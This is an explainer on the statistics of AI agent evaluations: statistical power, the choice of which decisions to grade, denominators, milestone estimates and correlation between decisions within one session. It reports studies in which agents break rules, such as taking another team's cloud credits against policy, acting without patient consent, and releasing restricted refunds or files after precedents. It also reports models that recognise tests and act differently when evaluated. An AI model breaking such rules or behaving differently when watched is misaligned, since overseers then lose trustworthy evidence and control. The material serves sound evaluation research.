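# Grading many decisions per agent session: statistical power and within-session correlation

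## Why one verdict per session gives weak evidence

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by choosing one action after another, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a company's payment system. Developers and outside testers evaluate agents by giving them tasks in a controlled environment and checking what they do. They often want to know whether a new model breaks a rule less often than the old one, or whether a change of instructions made any difference. Because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, the results always depend partly on chance, and how much depends on the number of observations the tester collects.

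A session is one complete run of an agent from a fresh start. Researchers also call it a run, episode, trajectory or rollout, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it a trial. A scenario is the task, environment and instructions that a tester can use to run several sessions. A grader scores what happened in a session. The grader may be a program that inspects the final state of a database, a second language model with a written rubric, or a person.

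An agent session usually yields a single pass or fail, however long it runs. In the guide's example of a refund task, graders check whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund under a limit and sent a confirmation, but binary scoring combines these checks into one result because every grader must pass. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 agent sessions from nine benchmarks, all with one binary score per task. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a 45-step coding session in which the agent reproduces a bug, fixes it in a single edit and continues testing, for which the benchmark records only one binary result.

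Giving one verdict per session makes sense for a test of capability, since a user whose software is still broken has little use for partial progress. Even then, the verdict leaves out much of what the model did. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack, it finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts but completed 22 steps on average. One verdict per session makes less sense for a test of propensity, meaning what an agent tends to do when it could do otherwise, because a long session may offer many chances to break the same rule.

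### The refund example

Suppose an agent handles refund requests for a shop, and each session contains ten requests that the shop's policy forbids it to approve. Approving one is a violation. Each forbidden request is a possible graded decision, a point where the agent could act rightly or wrongly and a grader records which it did. A tester runs two models for 50 sessions each to find out whether they differ. Over the long run, model A approves 10% of the forbidden requests and model B approves 20%, but the tester doesn't know these rates.

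If the grader checks only one of the ten forbidden requests in each session, each model supplies 50 independent graded decisions. On average, A will show 5 violations and B will show 10. (Failing any session with at least one violation would also give one verdict per session, but it would measure the share of sessions with a violation, which is a different rate.)

### What fifty verdicts can detect

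The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically strays from the true one through chance alone. For a proportion p observed over n independent decisions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the textbook formula:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 decisions, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points for model A and 5.7 for model B. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval. An interval calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the evaluation. If the tester observes rates of exactly 10% and 20%, the interval runs from about 2% to 18% for A and from about 9% to 31% for B.

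The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(4.2² + 5.7²), or 7.1 points. The 95% interval for the observed 10-point difference therefore runs from about −4 to +24 points. Because it includes zero, the tester can't rule out that the two models are equally bad.

A false positive is a declared difference where none exists, and the 1.96 in the interval limits its probability to about 5%. Statistical power is the probability that the evaluation detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. In the refund example, the true gap is 10 points, but the tester may declare a difference only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 × 7.1, or 13.9 points. Random variation therefore has to raise the observed gap almost 4 points above the true gap. The probability of this is 0.29, which is the evaluation's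 power.

So a tester who runs this evaluation will find no reportable difference between the models seven times out of ten, even though model B is twice as bad as model A. In roughly one evaluation in ten, model B will look no worse than model A.

With power this low, even the three in ten that find a difference exaggerate it. Only gaps of about 14 points or more pass the threshold, so every difference the tester declares overstates the true 10 points by about 40% or more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Card and colleagues, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, as strong evidence of this exaggeration in an older suite of language tests.

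To find how many sessions would be enough, the tester can turn the calculation round. Researchers commonly aim for power of 0.80. For two models with separate sessions and one graded decision in each, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_A)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. Putting in 10% and 20% gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 196 sessions per model.

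| Sessions per model, one graded decision each | Standard error of the difference | Power to detect 10% against 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 0.29 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.52 |
| 196 | 3.6 points | 0.80 |
| 263 | 3.1 points | 0.90 |

Because the gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, the number of sessions needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. To tell 10% from 15%, the tester needs about 683 sessions per model.

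Fifty sessions per model can still detect a large difference. With a 10% baseline, they would detect a model B that approved 40% of forbidden requests with power of about 0.96. Anthropic's guide advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks because early changes to an agent have large effects. It adds that mature agents may need larger or harder evaluations because the remaining effects are smaller. With 50 sessions and the same baseline, model B's rate must be about 32% for power to reach 0.80.

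### The price of more sessions

A sample of 196 is small for a question-and-answer test. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new question sets contain at least 1,000. An agent session costs far more than an answer because each of its many steps needs at least one call to the model.

The cost of each extra session varies widely. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 sessions for about $40,000, which is under $2 a session. Shi and colleagues list costs for one pass over several coding and assistant benchmarks. Dividing these by the number of tasks gives between $1.40 and $1.90 a session on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, but over $12 for the most expensive model on Commit0, which has 54 longer tasks. AISI's Zero Energy test, in which a model has to break into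 a simulated company network, is the most expensive of these. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 196 sessions would cost about $33,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $84,000 for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra's would take nearly a year if the tester ran them one after another. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that AISI used 12 runs per model. That was plenty for the result it got, since both newer models succeeded in every completed run and an older one never did, but 12 runs would give almost no evidence for telling a rate of 10% from one of 20%.

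At $2 a session, 196 sessions are affordable, and a tester with one question about two models should probably just buy them. But evaluations seldom cover only one question. Testing ten models under eight conditions, with 196 sessions for each combination, takes 15,680 sessions, or about $29,000 at the leaderboard's average price. Developers also repeat their evaluations after every change to the agent. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that repeating every evaluation on the leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and says that most current spending buys single runs with limited statistical power. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that evaluations are growing longer and more expensive while quick release cycles leave less time to run them.

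Shi and colleagues propose saving money by stopping a session once a classifier can predict its outcome. On three benchmarks, this cut the agents' steps by 13% to 26%. That reduction is useful but much smaller than the fourfold difference between 50 sessions and 196, and each session still gets only one verdict.

Many benchmark authors respond to the expense by not reporting uncertainty. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld, all influential agent benchmarks, as reporting results without confidence intervals or significance tests. Readers of such results can't tell whether a 10-point lead would hold up if the evaluation were repeated.

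### One verdict per run in practice

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a careful evaluation of this kind, but its evidence becomes thin once a tester divides it up. It measured how often agents break instructions to do something useful for almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Each of its seven tasks had an official route and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud credits. The agent may scale services down and request an extension, but it also has a tool that can take credits from another team, which policy forbids without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight variants, which changed conditions such as whether the policy was clear, the stakes were critical, or the official route worked at all. Each of ten models attempted every variant of every task three times.

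That makes 1,680 sessions, each with one verdict on whether the agent took the shortcut. The agent took it in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Each pairing of a model with a variant has only 21 sessions, from seven tasks repeated three times. There are 80 pairings, so the 86 cases average about one per pairing, and a single extra case raises a pairing's rate by almost 5 percentage points.

The cases are also unevenly spread across models. Two Gemini models account for 57 of them, and the other eight models account for 29. That is fewer than one case for every two pairings among those eight. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 have none.

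One verdict per session can still support coarse findings. The Gemini models took the shortcut in 17.0% of sessions, against 2.2% for the rest, and the difference remains distinguishable from zero after the authors allow for the small number of tasks. Blocking the official route raised the rate from 4 in 210 sessions to 37 in 210, pooled over all ten models. But a tester trying to confirm that effect, the largest in the study, in one model with the same average rates would have power of only about 0.43 with 21 sessions per condition. This figure uses the normal approximation above, which is rough at such small counts.

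The findings of no effect are weaker still. Telling the agent that success was critical changed the pooled rate by 0.0 points from a baseline of 1.9%. If the sessions are treated as independent, a 95% interval around that change extends about 2.6 points either way, so the true rate could have more than doubled. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through experiments borrowed from psychology, reports the same problem. Detecting a preference for legality as strong as the one in published human data takes about fifty trials, but the benchmark allots six, so a null result is weak evidence that the agent lacks the preference.

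Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge the low base rates and limited repetitions. The whole set of sessions cost only about $300, so they could reasonably have run more repeats. Their transcripts suggest that the individual decisions within a session may also provide evidence. In a follow-up experiment, one Gemini model transferred credits from the other team, reversed the transfer to respect the ban, then justified making a second transfer. The session's verdict is a single "yes", even though the model made several decisions about the same rule.

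The obvious remedy is to grade more decisions in each session. In the refund example, each session already contains ten forbidden requests, so grading them all would turn 50 graded decisions per model into 500 for little more than the cost of grading. If the 500 were independent, the standard error of the difference would fall from 7.1 points to 2.2 and power would rise from 0.29 to above 0.99. They are almost certainly not independent, because an agent that misreads the refund policy at the start of a session is likely to misapply it throughout. If the ten decisions in a session always came out the same, the last nine would add no information. *CogArena* gives some idea of how common this may be. It reports that agents that carry a record of their own actions readily settle into a repeated policy, and that 32% of the behavioural patterns it was designed to measure were untestable, mostly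 because the session ended early or the agent gave the same answer throughout. Statisticians can account for this correlation by using the design effect when planning a study and clustered standard errors when analysing it, but the value of the extra decisions depends on how closely the decisions within a session resemble one another.

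## Choosing which decisions to grade

Before counting decisions, a tester has to define what a decision is. In the refund example, the agent may approve or refuse a forbidden request, but it may also refund half the price, pass the request to a human colleague, or end the session with four requests unread. Each of these other cases needs a rule, and two sensible testers could choose rules that lead to different rankings of the same two models.

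The tester first names the behaviour and defines an opportunity for it, which is a point in a session where the agent could commit the violation, whether or not anyone grades it. The tester then places opportunities in the scenario or finds them in the transcripts, and writes the grading rule. Finally, before running any sessions, the tester fixes the denominator, which is the number to divide the violation count by.

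### From a behaviour to a grading rule

The behaviour's name should be specific enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether it happened. "Carelessness with money" is too loose. "Approving a refund that the policy forbids" is much better, though it still leaves open whether the agent must have read the policy. Approving the refund without opening the policy is a different mistake from approving it after reading the policy.

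*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell these apart. It gave 12 models office tasks that an agent could finish only by interfering with a protected item, such as a payment that still lacked an approval. In one version, the rule appeared only in an internal document, and a program checked when the rule's text had appeared in a tool's output. In the runs where the test software pressed the agent to finish, agents violated document rules 1,016 times. In 98.3% of these violations, the text had appeared before the agent first used a work tool, so very few could have happened because the agent had never been shown the rule.

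Their grading rule is also a good model. They count a violation if the tools' audit logs or the final state of the server show that the protected item changed, and nothing the agent writes about its own conduct affects the grade. They used a language model as judge only for questions that a program can't answer, such as the reason the agent gave. For refunds, a program can answer nearly every question from the payment log.

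The rule should also cover system errors. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, treats interface errors and other system errors as unsuccessful trials. That suits a test of reliability, because a failed order affects the customer whatever the cause. It works less well for a test of propensity, because if the payment tool crashes, the tester can't see whether the agent would have approved the refund. It is then better to rerun the session and report the number of reruns.

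### Planted and naturally arising decisions

The forbidden refund requests are planted decisions, because the tester wrote them into the scenario. Every model gets the same ten requests, and the tester knows the right answer to each in advance. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) also uses fixed queues, in which an earlier item can affect the decision on a later one.

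Other decisions arise from the agent's own earlier choices. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had small open models manage a simulated file system. The agent had to archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one, while a background job kept switching locks and announced only which file it had switched. Nobody told the agent which file to try next, so each attempt to move or delete a file resulted from its own choices. Qwen3-8B made 1.14 such attempts per session when it answered directly and 1.47 when it reasoned before each command, although both sets of sessions began from the same initial states.

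Decisions that arise naturally are closer to what happens in use. Long-running agents face more of them, and OpenAI observed in July 2026 that the persistence of such agents gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions. But these opportunities may be rare, they vary in difficulty, and two models seldom face the same ones. Planting decisions in the session removes these problems but makes the session less realistic.

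Starting the agent from saved session histories is a compromise. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 decision points per model from recorded sessions and had the model choose the next command at each point under several conditions. OpenAI's December 2026 account of how it measures alignment describes a similar method, in which different models continue de-identified production conversations from the same context. The situations arise naturally, and the number of decisions graded is fixed. However, the agent may be continuing a history it didn't produce, and if the tester records only the next command, the test misses later consequences. Decision points from the same session also aren't independent, and Qwen3-8B's 400 came from only 144 sessions.

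### The denominator problem

When decisions arise from the agent's own path, the agent's actions affect how many decisions count in the denominator of its violation rate. Mouseli and Moayedi's main measure is violations per eligible attempt. An eligible attempt is a command to move or delete a file that is still in the log folder, so the command would succeed if the file were unlocked. By this measure, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 130 of 570 attempts (22.8%) when answering directly and in 14 of 737 (1.9%) when reasoning before each command.

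This rate depends on which files the agent chooses to try, so the researchers also calculated a rate per opportunity, counting each file in the folder at each turn as one opportunity. Among files whose lock had not changed since the start, the direct agent moved unlocked files about 9 times as often as locked ones. For the reasoning agents the ratio was more than 100, so they did better than the direct agent on this measure too.

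They disagree in one of the saved-history experiments. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B at the same 400 decision points with and without an accurate table of every file's lock and location placed just before its command.

| Qwen3-8B at 400 saved decision points | Attempts | Violations | Violations per attempt | Violations per 100 decision points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 43 | 21 | 49% | 5.3 |
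| Accurate table | 101 | 32 | 32% | 8.0 |

With the table, the model checked files less and moved them more. Each attempt became safer, but the model made so many more attempts that total violations rose by half. The 95% interval for the increase is 0.5 to 5.1 violations per 100 decision points, so the increase is probably not due to sampling error. A tester would recommend the table based on the rate per attempt alone, but advise against it based on the rate per decision point alone. The rate per attempt describes how carefully the agent acts when it acts, while the rate per decision point describes how much damage follows from a given amount of exposure. For comparing models, the rate per decision point has the advantage that the agent can't change the denominator.

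With a fixed denominator, an agent can get a low violation rate by doing very little. Lee and colleagues found that the model gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool at all, so some of its apparent compliance was failure to carry out the task. Their evidence was a version of each scenario without the rule, where gpt-oss-20b also took the action least often even though it was permitted. Mouseli and Moayedi replayed their sessions to check for the same problem. Their reasoning agents archived more files than the direct agents and completed the task more often (for Qwen3-8B, in 76% of sessions against 44%), so inactivity does not explain their low violation rates.

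Stopping early causes similar trouble. Suppose a third refund model, C, ends every session after five forbidden requests and approves 40 of the 250 it reaches. Its rate is 16% per request reached but only 8% per request planted. Against model A's 10%, C looks worse by the first count and better by the second. (Sessions with different numbers of graded decisions also need a weighting rule in the analysis.)

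Ending the session at a violation is worse still. Suppose the shop's software closes a session at the first forbidden approval and, for simplicity, that the ten decisions are independent. Model A would then average 0.65 violations per session instead of 1, and model B 0.89 instead of 2. Divided by the ten planted requests, these give rates of 6.5% and 8.9%, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 2.4. Dividing by the number of requests the agent reached would avoid this under the same assumption, but letting the session continue is simpler.

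### Counting events and counting sessions

A violation count can remain informative when nearly every session fails. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on steering an agent through simulated city streets, with the simulation still running while the model was deciding. In the hardest setting, the agents reached their destination in 94.1% of sessions, but only 0.7%, or about 2 in 288, finished without a collision, a hazard or a traffic violation. At that level, a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict can hardly separate models. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per session, while the share of safe sessions could fall by at most 0.7 percentage points.

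Counting events requires a rule for when one event ends and the next begins. In this benchmark, an oil patch counts once each time the agent enters it, and can't count again until the agent has moved 4.5 metres away. Walking into the road counts once per excursion. A traffic violation and the collision that follows from it count as separate events. The refund evaluation needs a similar rule for an agent that approves a request, reverses the payment and approves the request again. This sequence counts as one violation if the unit is the request.

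Events also aren't always decisions. About 84% of the collisions happened while the model was still computing its next action. With more reasoning, collisions during the agent's own movements fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per session, but collisions during computation rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Xu and colleagues estimated each model's exposure by multiplying its average response time by its average number of decisions, and this product accounted for 93.4% of the variation in collision counts across models. The fit uses only eight models, but the count seems to reflect time spent standing in the street more than the quality of each choice. That makes it a poor measure of judgement, though it is a fair measure of harm in that environment.

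### Yes-or-no grades and graded scales

A yes-or-no grade does not record how good or bad the action was. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimisation problems, passes a solution if its quality score reaches 0.4. Several agents have similar pass rates around that threshold, but their rates diverge at stricter thresholds because some agents mostly produce solutions that barely pass.

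Partial scores recover some of this information, but there are many ways to calculate them. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) divides each web task into checkpoints and each checkpoint into steps, and defines four scores. Suppose a task has two checkpoints, and an agent gets 2 of 2 steps right in the first and 2 of 8 in the second. The agent scores 0% for complete success, 50% for completed checkpoints, 62.5% for the share of correct steps averaged across checkpoints, and 40% for correct steps overall. A tester who chooses a score after seeing the results can choose the most favorable one.

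Someone also has to check that the graded parts reflect the quality that matters. *MineExplorer* (2026) compared automatic milestones in the game Minecraft with human ratings on a five-point scale. Sessions that completed every milestone had an average rating close to 4, and sessions that failed every milestone averaged below 3. This suggests that the milestones match human ratings at the extremes, but it is weaker evidence about sessions that completed only some milestones.

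For a clear prohibition, a yes-or-no grade is usually enough, and graders find it easier to apply consistently. Severity may still matter, since a forbidden $5,000 refund hurts a shop more than a $5 one. The tester can record the amount of each forbidden refund and report the amounts separately, alongside the violation rate.

### Steps that depend on one another

An agent handling refund requests can receive the seventh whatever it did with the sixth, but an agent attacking a network never attempts the second machine if it fails to get into the first. In AISI's 32-step attack, for example, a session that fails at the third step yields no evidence about the remaining 29, so the tester can't count the steps as 32 opportunities.

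Google DeepMind proposed a way round this in 2024, known as the milestone method, which Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe and test. The purpose was to estimate the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task when complete successes are too rare to observe. The tester divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order, starts the agent at each one as if it had already completed those before, and estimates the success rate there. The estimate for the whole task is the product:

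P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of passing the second milestone after passing the first.

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each with probability 10%, so it completes the task 1% of the time. In 100 runs of the full task, the tester expects one success and has a 37% chance of seeing none, and the standard error of the estimated completion rate is 1.0 percentage point. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the tester expects ten successes at each and can estimate the completion rate by multiplying the two pass rates, which gives a standard error of about 0.43 points. If each milestone is about half of the task, the two designs require roughly the same amount of work.

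Højmark and colleagues confirmed the gain in precision but found that the method is biased. They tested it on ten multi-step tasks, with 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. When they counted a complete run as successful only if the agent had passed every milestone in order, the success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, as most users would, it fell outside for seven, and the method consistently underestimated it because agents had found solutions that didn't go through the milestones. Underestimation is a serious fault in a method for bounding danger, and it occurred even though the researchers had deliberately chosen sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method.

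A second difficulty is that a record of failures proves less if the agent can keep its progress after failing. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a DeepMind result in which two early Gemini models had failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts an agent could make in real use before the tester could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing was at most 1%. Counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, the limit is 185 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state, which the test can't check.

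Multiplying milestone pass rates gives the wrong success rate for the whole task when a shared factor determines the outcome of every step. If an agent passes every milestone in 10% of campaigns and none in the rest, separate tests of two milestones would each give 10%, and the product would be 1%, but the agent would finish the task 10% of the time. Milestones are still useful for showing where an agent gets stuck, but complete runs are a safer way to estimate the whole task's success rate whenever successes are common enough to count.

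### What extra decisions cost

Ten requests for forbidden refunds in one session may be more than an agent would see in a month of real work. If the requests are nearly identical, they measure one case ten times. A long run of suspicious requests may also lead the model to treat the session as a test.

OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about how a scenario is graded or overseen. In March 2026 it reported that its model o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 2% of such tests, and that this share rose to 20.6% over a stretch of training that included no alignment tests. Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour, so a tester can't assume that a model that recognises a test will look safer than it is.

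A later comparison found the opposite. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of respecting warnings and in similar situations from real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed correctly and in 22.8% where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

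OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production. This suggests that if models A and B recognise the refund evaluation as a test, their ranking may still be more reliable than their rates of 10% and 20%. The ranking would be less reliable if one model recognised the test much more often than the other.

The tenth forbidden request seems more likely than the first to reveal a test, though these results don't establish that. A tester can look for signs of this by comparing violation rates and written remarks about being tested between early and late positions in the queue. Asking the agent mid-session whether it suspects a test is a bad idea. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes experiments in which a control question alone alerted a model to the test.

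More realistic material helps somewhat. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, but warns that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers found that models continuing real conversations judged that they were being evaluated about as often as they did in production. This was not true of traditional tests. OpenAI cautions that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can still reveal that an environment is artificial.

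The last risk is measuring something other than the behaviour of interest. A tester who needs more decisions could also grade whether the agent verified each customer's identity and sent a confirmation. That would triple the number of graded decisions, but the resulting rate would average three behaviours, and a difference between models might come entirely from forgotten confirmations. Changing the conditions to make grading easier can also change what is measured. When Xu and colleagues paused the simulated street while the models were deciding, the model Inkling had the fewest collisions, but Claude Fable had the fewest when the street kept moving.

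### A checklist for the refund evaluation

The tester should write down these choices before the first session, since most of them could move the result by several points.

| To settle | Choice for the refund evaluation |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Approving a refund that the written policy forbids. Missing confirmations and identity checks stay out of the count. |
| Opportunity | Each forbidden request that the tester places in the queue, ten per session. |
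| Placement | The ten sit among twenty permitted requests and differ in product, amount and the customer's story. Both models get the same 50 shuffled orders. |
| Grading rule | A program reads the payment log. Any payment on a forbidden request, full or partial, is one violation, even if the agent later reverses or repeats it. Passing the request to a human is not a violation. |
| Denominator | 50 sessions of ten requests, or 500 per model. The software hands out requests one at a time, so the agent can't skip any. |
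| End of session | The session continues after a violation and ends when the queue is empty or time runs out. If some requests go unreached, the tester reports the rate per request planted and the rate per request reached. |
| Broken tools | The tester reruns any session in which the payment tool crashes, and reports how many. |
| Severity | The program records the amount of each forbidden refund, separately from the violation rate. |
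| Check for avoidance | The tester reports the share of permitted requests that each model approves. A model that refuses everything will show up here. |
| Check for recognition | After the sessions end, a grader marks every passage where the agent writes that it may be in a test, and the tester compares early requests with late ones. |

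## Why decisions in one session resemble each other

If model A approves the third of ten forbidden requests in a session, the tester should expect more approvals among the other nine than if it had refused. The decisions may have a shared cause, such as a misreading of the refund policy, that lasts the whole session and pushes every decision the same way. There may be carry-over, where one approval makes later approvals more likely. Or the agent's decisions may be unrelated, and the grades may resemble each other only because the grader repeated one mistake throughout the transcript.

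Any of these can raise the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the correlation between two graded decisions from the same session. It is 0 when the decisions are unrelated and 1 when they always come out the same. A tester can work out how precise a violation rate is without knowing the source of the correlation, only its size, but needs to know the source to decide what to do about it. A better grader removes grading errors but doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Carry-over can make the violation rate depend on the order and length of the queue.

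### Shared causes

Suppose model A misreads the policy in one session out of ten and approves 55% of the forbidden requests in that session. In the other nine it approves 5%. Its overall rate is still 10%. But a tester who sees it approve one request has reason to suspect a misreading, and the chance that it approves any other forbidden request in the same session is 32.5%. After a refusal, the chance is 7.5%. The ICC here is the difference between these two figures, 0.25. No decision affects another in this example, so once the tester knows whether the model misread the policy, one decision gives no further information about the others.

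Decisions in one session can resemble each other because they share a scenario. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and ordering it. Each model attempted each case in three sessions, and a program checked whether each action had the necessary permission, such as the patient's consent, when the agent took it. In 256 of the 658 pairings of a model with a case, the agent acted without permission in at least one session. In 68% of those 256, it did so in at least two. If every pairing had the same violation rate and the sessions were independent, the figure would be about 16%.

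This shows correlation between sessions of one scenario, not between decisions in one session. It is still good evidence for shared causes, because each session started fresh and nothing could carry over from the one before. Some models break rules more often than others everywhere, which explains part of the gap between 16% and 68%, but particular cases also trapped many models. In seven hard cases, agents reached every required outcome in 52 sessions and followed the full procedure in none of them, almost always because of one permission that they failed to get. In a case about a mobility scooter, 16 sessions reached every outcome, and all 16 contained the same false authorisation on a consent form. (A language model translated the agents' requests into operations for the program to check, so a recurring translation error could account for some of the repetition.)

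An early plan can also affect every later decision. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a route known to work at the start of a session, the share of sessions in which the model reached every outcome and broke no rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. But the route also gave the models some of the answers, such as when to ask for consent, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent's own plan has as strong an effect.

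Evidence about reading the rules is weaker. Agents could open a guide explaining when they needed consent. Averaged over nine models, permission violations occurred in 29% of sessions where the agent read the guide and 39% of sessions where it didn't. But the agents chose whether to read it, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways. An agent's belief about being tested could have a similar effect if it forms early and lasts. Such beliefs seem to matter, since the models in Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen's comparison respected warnings far less often when they mistook the test's purpose.

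A cause that is the same in every session creates no correlation between decisions in the data. If all 50 refund sessions use the same ambiguous policy, the agent may approve more requests in every session, and running more sessions with that policy won't reveal its effect. If the tester uses several policies, sessions with the same policy will resemble each other, and the analysis has to treat policy as another level of clustering.

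### Carry-over from earlier decisions

Now suppose model A never misreads the policy. It approves the first forbidden request with probability 10%. It approves the second with probability 32.5% if it approved the first, and 7.5% if it refused the first. The approval rate on the second request is again 10% and the correlation is again 0.25, but this time the correlation arises because the first decision affects the second.

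Agents tend to make decisions that resemble their earlier ones because their earlier actions stay in the context, the text the model reads before each new action, and language models tend to continue patterns in text. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that agents imitate their previous responses as if these were worked examples. In identical situations, agents imitated them more strongly when the context was longer.

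*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* provides the most direct test of carry-over in rule-following. The agent is a small model that runs on a user's device and handles requests from a larger model in the cloud. It can carry out a request, skip it or ask the user. It has three tasks: approving refunds, which need a manager's approval above a set limit; deleting old files, some of which are under a legal hold; and removing software packages, some of which are still in use.

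Each queue has ten items, and the item at position 7 is restricted, so releasing it is a violation. Every queue has two versions that differ only at position 3. One version has an ordinary item there. The other has a look-alike, which is subject to the same kind of restriction as item 7 but has been cleared for release, such as a large refund that a manager has approved, so releasing it is correct. If the agent judged each item only by its own record, the violation rate at position 7 would be the same in both versions.

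It was higher after the look-alike in all 13 models tested. The table gives six of them.

| Model | Violations at item 7 after an ordinary item | Violations at item 7 after a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 84 of 1,536 (5.5%) | 813 of 1,536 (52.9%) |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 49 of 192 (25.5%) | 92 of 192 (47.9%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2 of 192 (1.0%) | 58 of 192 (30.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 of 192 (0.5%) | 45 of 192 (23.4%) |
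| granite-4.2-8B | 10 of 192 (5.2%) | 27 of 192 (14.1%) |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 of 1,536 (0.0%) | 4 of 1,536 (0.3%) |

For Nemotron-3.5, the 95% interval for the rise is 38 to 57 percentage points. The results for the least affected models are less certain, because the researchers reported each model at the sampling setting that produced its largest effect in a confirmatory test. At the setting common to all models, Seed-OSS-36B and Qwen3.8-27B committed no violations in either version.

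The paired queues show that the look-alike affects the later decision, but not whether the agent is responding to the item or to its own decision about it. The researchers took sessions in which the agent had released the look-alike, changed only the recorded action to a skip or a question to the user, and reran the model at item 7. In all seven models in the pooled test, the decision at item 7 moved towards the edited action. The same edit to an ordinary item moved the skip rate only about a fifth as much. So the agents were following their own earlier action, mostly when it concerned a similar item.

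Removing the look-alike's turn from sessions that had ended in a violation cut the probability of the violation by over 90% in the two Qwen3.5 models, but by only 23% to 31% in GLM-4.7-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade-2, so most of the tendency in those two must have come from elsewhere. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the look-alike's effect in every model tested. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most of the models they asked wrote that the restricted item was allowed, which suggests a mistaken judgement more than a knowing breach.

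One precedent was enough to produce the effect, and three more added little. The effect did not fade over the distances tested. Nemotron-3.5 violated in 54% of sessions when the look-alike came immediately before the restricted item and in 59% when it came eight items earlier. Qwen3.5-4B violated more often after approving a larger refund. With a forbidden refund of 2,400, it violated in 14% of sessions after correctly approving a refund of 210 and in 56% after correctly approving one of 2,150.

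These results complicate the refund evaluation, which mixes ten forbidden requests with twenty permitted ones. If some permitted requests are large refunds with a manager's approval, correctly approving them could make later violations more likely. Sessions where these refunds come early in the shuffled queue would then have more violations than sessions where they come late.

### Errors that lead to more errors

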